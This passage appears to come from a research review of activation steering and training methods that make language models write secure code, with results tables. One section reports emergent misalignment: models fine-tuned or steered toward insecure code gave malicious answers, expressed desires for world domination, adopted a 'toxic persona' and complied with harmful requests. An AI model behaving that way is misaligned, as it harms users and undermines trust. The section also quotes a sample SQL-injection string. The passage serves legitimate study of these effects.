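A program counts as valid if it compiles or parses, its imports exist, and it connects the required operations with suitable arguments. This is a weaker standard than functional correctness because the researchers did not run the programs. They considered running them, but in an AI-assisted review of 500 outputs, only 76 were suitable for reusable tests.

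The table gives percentages without steering and with CrypSteer at α = 1:

| Model | Secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 72.7 → 69.5 | 47.5 → 57.2 |
| CodeGemma | 46.3 → 56.7 | 37.9 → 39.3 | 21.3 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 56.2 → 67.0 | 74.7 → 72.0 | 44.8 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.2 → 69.5 | 73.8 → 72.2 | 50.6 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 → 68.7 | 89.1 → 86.9 | 55.8 → 60.9 |

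Security rose by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points, and the share of programs that were both secure and valid rose by 2.32 to 9.67 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, every gain was statistically significant except Qwen2.5-Coder's in the last column.

Of Llama's 6,000 unsteered programs, 3,725 were secure, 4,360 were valid and 2,851 were both. With CrypSteer, 4,625 were secure, 4,170 were valid and 3,431 were both. The number of secure programs rose by 900, but the number that were also valid rose by only 580, so about a third of the gain was in programs with structural faults. Among valid programs, the secure share rose from 65% to 82%. SCS-Code barely changed the secure share of Llama's working programs on CodeGuard+, but those tasks cover many more weaknesses.

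The researchers also compared CrypSteer with three simpler vectors. One was a separate mean difference for each combination of language and mistake. The others were single averages over all repairs, with and without scaling to length one. For Llama, each cell gives the percentages of secure programs, valid programs, and programs that were both:

| Llama 3.1 | Reversed (α = −1) | Added (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
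| Separate vectors | 39.3 / 67.0 / 28.3 | 71.9 / 68.2 / 52.3 |
| Average of raw repairs | 46.0 / 64.7 / 32.1 | 72.1 / 70.0 / 54.4 |
| Average of scaled repairs | 37.6 / 58.7 / 23.1 | 74.9 / 69.5 / 56.3 |
| CrypSteer | 33.2 / 53.8 / 18.2 | 77.1 / 69.5 / 57.2 |

Scaling the repairs helped in all five models, and choosing a principal component added much less. Compared with the scaled average, CrypSteer significantly improved security only in Llama, and it did not significantly change any model's share of outputs that were both secure and valid. The scaled average would probably work as a simple version of the method.

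CrypSteer scored higher than the separate vectors on the combined measure in every model, but significantly higher only in Llama. This is surprising because each separate vector was built for exactly the language and mistake in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a vector built from one kind of program also picks up details of the surrounding code, which cancel out over a more varied collection. The clearest example is predictable random output, where the separate vectors lowered security in all five models while CrypSteer raised it.

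### Hard-coded keys and passwords

Hard-coded credentials improved by nearly as much as the average mistake, but from a much lower starting point. The next table shows percentages before and after steering:

| Model | Keys, secure | Keys, secure and valid | Passwords, secure | Passwords, secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 55.2 → 67.3 | 43.2 → 43.3 | 36.7 → 48.8 | 27.7 → 35.2 |
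| CodeGemma | 17.5 → 25.0 | 7.7 → 13.2 | 24.5 → 31.3 | 13.2 → 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29.2 → 43.8 | 24.8 → 32.5 | 14.0 → 19.8 | 9.5 → 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 54.0 → 57.8 | 47.3 → 45.8 | 22.8 → 25.5 | 13.3 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 46.2 → 53.7 | 41.8 → 47.3 | 25.3 → 43.2 | 24.2 → 39.8 |

The results for keys also cover keys from a general-purpose random generator. Averaged over the five models, security rose by 9.1 points for both keys and passwords, compared with 9.7 points over all ten mistakes. After steering, about half of the key programs and only a third of the password programs were secure. In every model, one of these two mistakes had the lowest security score before and after steering.

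For keys, much of the gain disappears when the programs must also be valid. The share of programs that were both secure and valid rose by 3.5 points on average, and it hardly changed in Llama, although security there rose by 12 points. For passwords, the combined share rose by 5.6 points, the same as the average over all mistakes, but more than half of that gain came from DeepSeek.

Vectors built specifically for keys or passwords raised average security by only about one point more than CrypSteer did, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from sharing one direction among ten mistakes. The repair itself may be harder. Many generated programs are small demonstrations that need a password to run, and the easiest way to supply one is to write it into the code. Reading it from the environment takes an extra step, and the user has to set it there first.

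The results for other mistakes fit this explanation. The largest average gains were for the number of key-derivation rounds (14.4 points) and the length of RSA keys (13.7 points), where changing one number is enough to fix the mistake. The key-derivation check is also lenient, accepting 1,000 rounds, a hundredth of the number in the secure training examples. The smallest gain, 3.1 points, was for predictable random output, where THEA also reported its smallest reduction.

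The percentage for each mistake is based on 600 programs generated from only 20 prompts, so small differences between mistakes may reflect the wording of a few tasks.

### Leaving out the language or the mistake

The researchers next rebuilt each direction without the language of the target task, without its type of mistake, or without either. The table gives the rise in security in percentage points:

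| Model | Nothing left out | Language left out | Mistake left out | Both left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 13.20 | 13.42 |
| CodeGemma | 10.42 | 9.53 | 8.27 | 8.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10.80 | 11.37 | 10.20 | 9.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.28 | 5.02 | 3.87 | 4.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6.85 | 5.10 | 6.53 | 6.73 |

When the target mistake was left out of the data used to build the vector, the models kept 73% to 95% of the gain. The combined measure also rose in every case, though by only 1.57 points in Qwen2.5-Coder. A vector can therefore reduce cryptographic mistakes that were not used to build it. None of the earlier one-weakness methods had shown this as systematically.

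It is less certain how far this transfer reaches, because the mistakes overlap. When predictable keys are left out, the remaining data still includes predictable initialization vectors and salts, which have much the same repair. The researchers acknowledge that they also kept the layer and the value of σ they had chosen using all the data. A stricter test would leave out every repair that calls a random generator and then measure security on the key tasks. The study has no tasks outside cryptography, so it doesn't show whether the direction would help against SQL injection.

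### Reversing and doubling the push

Reversing CrypSteer's direction lowered security by 11 to 29 points, a stronger effect than adding it had. Security fell most in Llama, where the share of valid programs also dropped, from 72.7% to 53.8%. Some of Llama's security loss, unlike Qwen2.5-Coder's, is therefore probably due to general damage to the model. The study has no control with random vectors, but a random vector seems unlikely to raise security when added and lower it when reversed in all five models.

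Doubling the steering strength toward secure code from α = 1 to α = 2 reduced validity and lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid in four of the five models. The researchers propose adding another direction, similar to DuoSteer's correctness vector, learned from repairs that make a program valid again while keeping its secure choice.

### Three ways to build a direction

The study also compares CrypSteer with the recipes behind SCS-Code and Surgical Repair. For SCS-Code, the researchers turned all 48,000 pairs into choices between two programs and took the difference at the answer. For Surgical Repair, they wrote 144 pairs of instructions that asked for a secure or an insecure implementation. Sandoval describes a separate vector for each vulnerability type, but here the researchers averaged the differences into one. They then added all three vectors at the same layer,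 with the same length, on the same prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of secure programs, followed by the percentage that were both secure and valid:

| Model | No steering | Surgical Repair recipe | SCS-Code recipe | CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 62.1 / 47.5 | 66.6 / 50.6 | 75.5 / 58.5 | 77.1 / 57.2 |
| CodeGemma | 46.3 / 21.3 | 51.2 / 23.8 | 51.5 / 25.0 | 56.7 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 56.2 / 44.8 | 60.3 / 45.1 | 63.2 / 50.1 | 67.0 / 50.5 |
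| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.2 / 50.6 | 64.4 / 51.0 | 65.4 / 51.4 | 69.5 / 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 / 55.8 | 63.4 / 56.6 | 62.2 / 55.0 | 68.7 / 60.9 |

CrypSteer produced the most secure code in all five models. It was significantly better than the SCS-Code recipe in four of them and significantly better than the Surgical Repair recipe in all five. The differences were smaller when programs also had to be valid. CrypSteer was then significantly better than the SCS-Code recipe only in DeepSeek, and the SCS-Code recipe scored slightly higher in Llama.

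The researchers caution that each method might do better with its own layer and strength. The common layer suits CrypSteer because they chose it by probing averaged program activations, the same kind they used to build its vector. It is probably close to ideal for SCS-Code too, which originally steered most models at layer 12 or 13. Surgical Repair is at a greater disadvantage because it was designed around a failure diagnosed at the final layer.

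The SCS-Code vector in this test also comes entirely from cryptographic pairs, unlike Wendlinger and colleagues' original general vector. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the general vector would reduce hard-coded keys.

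## What insecure-code steering changes outside code

SCS-Code adds its vector at every token, so in a general-purpose assistant it would alter answers about medicine or travel as well as programs. This could matter because the direction may represent more than code. The unsafe-code latent in Claude 3 Sonnet also responded to pictures of people getting past security measures, and training a model to write insecure code can change how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

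### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a vulnerable program. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained this way sometimes fantasized about world domination or chose Hitler as an ideal dinner guest, as Arditi and Chen (2025) recount in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour “emergent misalignment”.

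According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples also contained vulnerabilities, so vulnerable code alone can't explain the change. One difference is that an author who hands over vulnerable code without a warning seems careless or hostile, unlike a teacher demonstrating a flaw.

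### Which latents rose in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. Working at OpenAI, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and computed the change in each latent's average activation:

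Δᵢ = average fᵢ after fine-tuning − average fᵢ before fine-tuning

Ten of the 1,000 latents that rose most were selected for their effect when used to steer the original GPT-4o. They produced the most malicious answers while leaving no more than 10% of the model's answers incoherent.

The researchers named the most effective latent "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by having it play an unrestrained character. Adding its direction to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made malicious answers rarer. None of the ten latents has a label about code. Of the other nine, six relate to sarcasm, understatement or scathing reviews, and three to fiction and first-person narrative.

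The search could easily have missed a latent for insecure code. It used questions like "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?", which are unlikely to activate a code latent. The ranking also averaged over nine fine-tuned models, most of them trained on bad advice. The results therefore show which latents drive malicious answers, but they don't show that latents for insecure code stayed the same.

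The model trained on insecure code gave fewer malicious answers than those trained on bad advice, more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, and had the most distinctive pattern of active latents. Some evidence of a character doesn't depend on SAEs. When Wang and colleagues rewarded insecure code from a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had no safety training, the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

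Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. In their view, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, so the model also shows that character's other behaviour. Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made the bad-advice data easier for it to predict, which supports this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues that the relevant directions exist before any misaligned fine-tuning, since its method extracts them at that stage.

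A model can write insecure code without taking on the malicious character. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects. This hardly raised the toxic-persona latent, and in the versions that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were malicious. They also retrained the insecure-code model on correct health advice. Nearly all the malicious answers disappeared, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

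### The replication on Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen repeated part of this work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their results support the idea of persona latents, but they induced misalignment by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and did not test insecure code. They measured how fine-tuning changed the activations just before the model's answer, and compared this change with each latent's direction. From the 200 closest matches in each model, they chose ten by hand.

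The Llama latents respond to things such as jailbreak personas, psychological manipulation, supremacist language and scams. The Qwen latents mostly respond to sarcasm, prejudice, cruelty and fictional villains, but one of the ten responds to SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It responds to discussions of web security and to the strings an attacker types, such as `' OR '1'='1`, rather than to the careless query that lets the attack succeed. Training on bad medical advice strengthened this latent, so the model may associate attack code with other things hostile characters do. The latent had the weakest match of the ten, and Arditi and Chen report no separate steering result for it.

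Setting all ten latents to zero significantly reduced the share of misaligned answers in each model but did not eliminate them. In Llama, the activation of the chosen latents also rose after training on *good* medical advice, though by less. Higher activation alone is therefore weak evidence that a latent causes misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful or harmless answers about medicine, law or security, then compared the harmful and harmless versions within each field so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. In the harmful versions, latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. Most of the latents with the largest shifts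 had no apparent connection with alignment.

About a fifth of the latents that Vetter and colleagues selected for steering caused coherent misalignment, and the size of a latent's rise didn't predict its effect. In three of the models, they also steered with random latents from the same strongly shifted group. At their best settings, these produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected latents. The effect therefore depends on which latent one steers, not just on disturbing the model.

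### A vector from insecure-code fine-tuning

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector could reproduce the effect without changing the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on insecure code, took the average change in its activations as a vector, and added the vector to the original model. They did the same with secure code. The table shows how often each version gave a coherent, harmful answer to 313 requests from StrongREJECT and 300 from HEx-PHI, two collections of requests that a model should refuse:

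| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.81% | 28.67% |
| Original with insecure-code vector | 23.32% | 35.33% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.90% | 15.00% |
| Original with secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

The insecure-code vector represented more than code. A model judge scored the harmful answers from 0 to 100 for unrequested programming content. On StrongREJECT, the average was 40 for the fine-tuned model and 11 for the steered one. The vector also raised the rate of harmful answers in five other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one rate rose from 2.24% to 20.45% and the other from 4.33% to 34.00%.

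These tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment in the original sense is broader, because the models gave malicious answers to innocent questions. A vector that only weakened refusal could produce the figures in the table without making the model hostile.

The secure-code result is a useful control because nearly all of the answers were coherent, so a broken model can't explain the absence of harmful ones. With no harmful answers among 313, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. Cao and colleagues used the same steering strength for both vectors but did not give them the same length. If training on secure code changed the model less, its vector would be shorter and would have a weaker steering effect. Random vectors of the same length as the insecure-code vector would be a stronger control, particularly because earlier work that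 Cao and colleagues cite found that random vectors can also weaken refusal.

The secure-code vector also doesn't reproduce every effect of secure-code fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 10% and 15% of the requests. An average change in activations therefore doesn't capture everything fine-tuning changes, and a model can be harmful even when the vector derived from it is harmless.

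### Comparing two models or two programs

The vectors in most secure-code studies come from a different subtraction. Cao and colleagues gave the same prompt x to two models:

v = average over prompts of [a(x, fine-tuned model) − a(x, original model)]

With contrastive pairs, a single model reads a vulnerable and a secure program instead.

Suppose a toy activation has two numbers, the first representing an insecure coding pattern and the second a hostile character. On a coding request, the original model's activation might be (0, 0) and the fine-tuned model's (1, 3). The difference, (1, 3), is mostly character. If the original model reads a vulnerable program and a secure one, its activations might be (2, 0) and (0, 0). Their difference, (2, 0), contains only the coding pattern.

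Cao and colleagues computed their vector from coding requests without answers, so the text contained no vulnerable programs. The vector includes every way training changed how the model prepares to reply, including any change in character or willingness to refuse. With contrastive pairs, both sides use the same model weights, so the difference can't include anything fine-tuning would have added. The figures of 23% and 35% therefore can't be assumed to hold for SCS-Code, DuoSteer or CrypSteer.

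However, contrastive pairs don't rule out the problem. If the model associates the vulnerable program with a slightly hostile author, its activation might be (2, 1), and some of the character will remain in the vector. The risk is probably greatest when the pairs are instructions to write secure or insecure code, as in *Surgical Repair* and some of the Phi-1.5 prompts, because asking for insecure code may suggest a bad character. Yan and Yao kept programs from such prompts out of their vectors. CrypSteer's pairs, which differ by one small edit, seem least likely to suggest different authors.

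Direct evidence on vectors for writing vulnerable code is limited and mixed. Cao and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors optimized to make a model write vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions, while Korznikov and colleagues, using different vectors, found little spread from one domain to another. Dunefsky and Cohan did not use contrastive code pairs, but their result shows that a vector can have this effect without coming from a fine-tuned model.

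The effect also depends on the vector's sign. A developer would steer toward secure code, which might move the model away from a hostile character if its representations of insecure code and hostility overlap. Reversing the vector makes code less secure and, given the same overlap, could also make the model more hostile.

### The cost to general ability

Steering can also damage abilities not obviously related to its target. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a clear early example in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They identified a latent that was active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then clamped its activation to 10 or 12 to make the model refuse harmful requests more often.

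| Refusal latent | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not clamped | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

The refusal rates were measured on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests school-level maths. The model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so the lower scores reflect worse answers. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, also fell, from 65.00% to 60.11% and 53.82%. The researchers kept the part of the activation that the SAE could not reconstruct, so reconstruction error is unlikely to have caused the drops.

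The experiment held one latent from a fairly small SAE at a high value throughout. The side effects could be much smaller if a tool set a latent to zero only when it fired. But the experiment shows that a successful safety intervention can seriously damage unrelated abilities, much as steering for security alone broke programs before DuoSteer added a correctness vector.

### Predicting side effects before steering

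Running every benchmark for every candidate latent would take a lot of computing time. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether simple properties of a latent can predict if steering with it will cause side effects. These properties include how closely the latent's direction resembles those of other latents, which latents tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction changes token scores.

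For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan added the latent's direction at the end of short passages and measured the change in token scores, Δ. Stability is the average similarity between the change in each passage and the mean change:

stability = average of |cos(Δ in one passage, mean Δ)|

If the changes in two passages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the stability is about 0.71. If both are (1, 0), the stability is 1. Duan also counted how many latents in a later layer moved noticeably, relative to the size of the change in token scores. A lower count means the intervention is more contained.

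In all four models, predictions based on these properties were more accurate than predictions based on how often or how strongly a latent fires, but the most useful property varied between models. Duan then used the predictions to choose from latents that had been left out of the fitting. In GPT-2 small, the latents predicted to be clean were more stable and more contained than those predicted to be messy. In Llama-3.1-8B, they disturbed about a quarter fewer later latents per unit of effect, but were not significantly more stable.

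Such a screen could narrow the list of candidate latents for secure coding, but it can't replace testing. Duan used Wikipedia passages rather than code, and did not measure benchmark scores or harmful answers. A latent could disturb few others and still change one that matters for refusal. Directions from contrastive pairs would also need a modified screen, since some predictors require activation values that only SAE latents have.

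### What the secure-code studies tested

The main evaluations of secure-code steering concentrate on programming:

| Study or method | What the main tests covered |
|---|---|
| THEA | Vulnerabilities in generated code; the abstract also reports no loss of performance, without naming the tests |
| Phi-1.5 experiment | Database functions, with a factorial and a greeting function as side checks |
| Yu and colleagues | Code security and HumanEval's Python problems |
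| *Surgical Repair* | Insecure generation and general code quality |
| SCS-Code | Security and function on CodeGuard+ and CWEval |
| DuoSteer | Security and function on five weaknesses |
| CrypSteer | Cryptographic programs only |

THEA's performance check may have included tasks outside code. The other tests in the table could not detect a change in general knowledge, refusal or conversation, so a good HumanEval score doesn't show that a model still refuses harmful requests. The published steering example for the unsafe-code latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is also limited to code.

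Steering only on coding requests would limit the risk, though many conversations mix code with other subjects. Yu and colleagues' probes could also limit it, but it is unknown how often they would fire on ordinary prose.

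## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Yan and Yao tested their steering method, DuoSteer, and Wendlinger and colleagues tested theirs, SCS-Code, against prompting or fine-tuning a model to write secure code. Steering usually gave a better balance of security and correctness. However, some of the competing methods were weak versions of their kind, and neither test included SecVecCoder, a recent training method with much larger reported gains.

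### Changing the prompt or the choice of tokens

The simplest defence is a security hint in the prompt. Yan and Yao's version warns that certain vulnerabilities may arise and lists mistakes to avoid, with a different list for each weakness. The model processes the hint like any other text, so the hint can influence the whole plan of a program. The hint can also include a specific repair, such as checking that a file path stays inside one folder, whereas a steering vector can only push the activations in one direction.

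To write a specific hint, someone must know which weakness to expect. Retrieval automates this step. SecCoder, for example, searches a collection of secure programs and adds relevant ones to the prompt. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses a language model's risk analysis to guide code generation. *PRECEPT* (2026) uses evolving security principles to improve coding agents.

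Constrained decoding, which Fu and colleagues proposed alongside CodeGuard+, restricts which tokens the model may choose without changing the prompt. The rules for a task list words that a secure program should contain and words that it must not. A rule for copying text in C might forbid `strcpy`. These rules can be very effective on the tasks they were written for, but a developer has to write them for each task.

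### Training on secure and vulnerable code

SVEN's trained prefix works somewhat like a hint that isn't made of words. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the vectors that later tokens can draw on. SafeCoder, a later method from the same researchers, changes the weights. It trains on ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's abilities, on secure programs to make them more likely, and on vulnerable programs to make them less likely. For a token in a vulnerable program to which the model gives probability p, the usual form of this last penalty is

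−log(1 − p)

If the model gives a vulnerable token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3, and if the probability is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on vulnerable tokens the model is likely to write.

Other researchers borrowed methods from alignment, the field that tries to make models behave as people intend. The developers of ProSec (2025) call their approach "proactive security alignment". Localized preference optimization (LPO), also from 2025, trains on a secure and a vulnerable program for the same task and focuses on the tokens that differ. It scores a program c of T tokens as

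s(c) = (1/T) Σₜ mₜ log p(cₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 1 at a token that differs between the two programs and 0 elsewhere. The main part of the loss is

−log σ(β [s(secure) − s(vulnerable)] − γ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the scale, and γ sets how far the secure program should score above the insecure one. For a pair of SQL programs, most of the training signal comes from the question mark and the quotation mark, not from the dozens of tokens that the programs share. A small second term keeps the shared tokens likely, so the model can still write the rest of the program.

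### Subtracting an insecure model

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, apply the arithmetic of steering to a model's weights. They train one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code. Each copy's weights minus the original weights W₀ give a task vector, τₛ for secure code and τᵥ for vulnerable code. Their method, SecVecCoder, combines the two:

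W = W₀ + τₛ − θ τᵥ

The result is an ordinary model that needs no intervention while it writes. Changing θ, the strength of the subtraction, requires no further training.

The method depends on the two vectors being different enough. Suppose the first number in a toy task vector represents the general style of the training programs and the second represents security. Ordinary fine-tuning might give τₛ = (3, 1) and τᵥ = (3, −1), since both copies learn the same style. With θ = 1.5, the combined change is

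(3, 1) − 1.5 (3, −1) = (−1.5, 2.5)

The model becomes more secure but moves away from a style that both copies had learned. If LPO gives τₛ = (1, 2) and τᵥ = (1, −2), the result is (−0.5, 5), a larger gain in security with a smaller loss of the shared style.

Real task vectors follow this pattern. In six open coding models, ordinary fine-tuning on secure code and on vulnerable code changed the weights in similar ways, with cosine similarities between the two changes of 0.33 to 0.77. With LPO, the similarities ranged from −0.73 to 0.03. The researchers therefore used LPO for SecVecCoder, training LoRA adapters on the 803 program pairs released with SVEN. These adapters are small additions to the weights, and training them takes much less computing than retraining the whole model.

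They tested SecVecCoder on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks covering the nine weaknesses in its training data, and on 12 tasks covering four other weaknesses. For each task, each model wrote 100 programs. The table gives the percentage of programs that both worked and were secure, first for the nine familiar weaknesses and then for the four new ones:

| Model | No defence | SVEN | SafeCoder | DeepGuard | SecVecCoder |
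|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5 / 73.3 | 75.8 / 74.7 | 77.9 / 73.0 | 80.5 / 70.3 | 90.4 / 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0 / 36.7 | 64.0 / 59.0 | 75.3 / 67.7 | 73.4 / 37.0 | 96.0 / 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6 / 57.5 | 49.4 / 63.7 | 69.4 / 83.0 | 69.6 / 39.0 | 73.4 / 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1 / 51.3 | 75.5 / 64.7 | 79.3 / 63.3 | 68.7 / 48.7 | 68.2 / 68.7 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2 / 44.2 | 69.4 / 45.3 | 64.5 / 76.0 | 59.5 / 36.0 | 74.8 / 56.7 |
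| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2 / 46.7 | 62.4 / 54.7 | 68.0 / 78.3 | 67.8 / 29.3 | 70.6 / 48.7 |

SecVecCoder raised the share for familiar weaknesses by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points and beat every earlier defence in five of the six models. On the new weaknesses, SafeCoder averaged slightly higher, at 73.6% compared with SecVecCoder's 70.7%, but its training data had included three of the four.

Leaving the secure vector out of the formula lowered the share for familiar weaknesses by 8.0 points on average, and leaving out the subtraction lowered it by 11.1 points. Training a model toward secure code therefore gave only part of the benefit, even with LPO.

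The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the formula and θ = 1.5 using results on the same 17 tasks. Each task is worth almost six percentage points, and the 100 programs for a task were probably much alike, since the models sampled with very little randomness. The results for new weaknesses come from tasks that weren't used to choose the settings, but there are only 12 of those tasks.

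The study includes no steering or prompting baseline. A rough comparison with steering is possible for StarCoder2-7B, which Wendlinger and colleagues steered on the full CodeGuard+ benchmark. Steering with SCS-Code raised the model's joint share by 0.9 points, while SecVecCoder raised it by 12.4. This difference suggests that SecVecCoder may be more effective, but it was tested on fewer tasks, with a different prompt format and one analyser instead of two.

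### Hints and fine-tuning against DuoSteer

Yan and Yao provide the most detailed comparison between steering and its alternatives. They ran Llama-3.1-8B with security hints, after fine-tuning, and with DuoSteer, which adds security and correctness vectors at selected attention heads. Each cell gives the vulnerability rate V, the share of working programs C and the joint score C(1 − V), in per cent:

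| | No defence | Hints | Fine-tuning | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022, path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 / 48.9 | 21.4 / 51.4 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 52.9 / 39.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 / 43.0 |
| CWE-079, cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 / 40.7 | 15.7 / 86.3 / 72.8 | 70.6 / 72.5 / 21.3 | 3.9 / 82.3 / 79.1 |
| CWE-094, code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 / 12.5 | 25.5 / 13.7 / 10.2 | 47.1 / 2.0 / 1.1 | 37.2 / 27.5 / 17.2 |
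| CWE-295, certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 / 38.8 | 9.8 / 33.3 / 30.0 | 19.6 / 51.0 / 41.0 | 7.8 / 60.8 / 56.0 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 / 20.8 | 11.8 / 15.7 / 13.8 | 23.5 / 45.1 / 34.5 | 0.0 / 94.1 / 94.1 |
| Average | 41.9 / 57.7 / 32.3 | 16.8 / 40.1 / 33.4 | 37.3 / 44.7 / 27.4 | 15.8 / 65.2 / 57.9 |

On security alone, the hints were almost as good as DuoSteer. They lowered the average vulnerability rate to 16.8%, only a point above DuoSteer's, and reduced path traversal and code injection more than DuoSteer did. The difference is in correctness. Hints lowered it for all five weaknesses, most severely for unsafe deserialization, where the number of working programs fell from 30 to 8 out of 51. The joint score improved only for cross-site scripting. (The paper's text says that hints worsened the joint score for three weaknesses, but its results show four, including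 path traversal.)

For certificate validation, hints also increased the number of flagged programs from three to five. Yan and Yao suspect that the hints led the model to attempt defensive code that it couldn't write correctly. If so, the same hints might reduce correctness less in a stronger model. Some of the measured loss may also come from how correctness was judged, because GPT-4.1 compared programs with the original task and might have counted an added restriction as a departure from it. The paper reports unit tests for the unsteered and DuoSteer programs but not for the hinted ones.

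DuoSteer also benefited from settings chosen on the test questions. With settings chosen on held-out pairs, its joint score was still higher than the hints' score for every weakness, but by only 1.6 points for path traversal and about three points each for cross-site scripting and code injection, differences of one or two programs. It led by 20 points for certificate validation and 80 for unsafe deserialization, and these two weaknesses account for nearly all of its advantage over hints.

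### Whether the fine-tuned model was a fair rival

Fine-tuning did worse than hints on average and made two weaknesses more common. The number of flagged programs rose from 28 to 36 out of 51 for cross-site scripting and from 3 to 10 for certificate validation. For code injection, the number of working programs fell from 13 to 1.

The researchers fine-tuned all of Llama's weights using a set of 5,000 secure, working programs that Llama itself had generated, 1,000 for each weakness. Training used 4,750 of them once each, in about 150 updates, and took 18 minutes on four GPUs. The training data included no vulnerable programs marked as examples to avoid, and training weighted every token of a program equally.

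This was a weak form of security training. The task vectors show that ordinary fine-tuning on secure programs changed the weights in much the same way as fine-tuning on vulnerable ones. The paper includes no comparison with SafeCoder, DeepGuard or preference training. It describes only one training configuration, whereas the researchers tried many combinations of heads and strengths for DuoSteer. The collapse on code injection is surprising in a model trained on its own working programs, and suggests that the set-up was poor or that the training tasks differed too much from the test.

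A stronger baseline could use the same data. The researchers had 4,260 contrastive pairs from ordinary prompts, more than five times as many as SecVecCoder's training used. LPO might benefit less from these pairs, though, because the two programs in most pairs differ in many places, so it would treat much of each program as relevant to security. Without such a test, the DuoSteer results show that steering beat a short course of ordinary fine-tuning, but not that it beats security training in general.

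### Using hints and steering together

Hints and steering might work better together than either does alone if they help in different ways. Yan and Yao tested this by adding DuoSteer, with its settings unchanged, to the hinted prompts.

For unsafe deserialization, steering raised the hinted model's joint score from 13.8 to 52.6 and lowered its vulnerability rate from 11.8% to 2.0%, but DuoSteer without hints scored 94.1. The combination beat DuoSteer alone only for path traversal (47.4 compared with 43.0) and code injection (18.9 compared with 17.2). For path traversal, it was still slightly worse than using no defence, which scored 48.9. The researchers think choosing new steering strengths for the hinted prompts might improve the other results.

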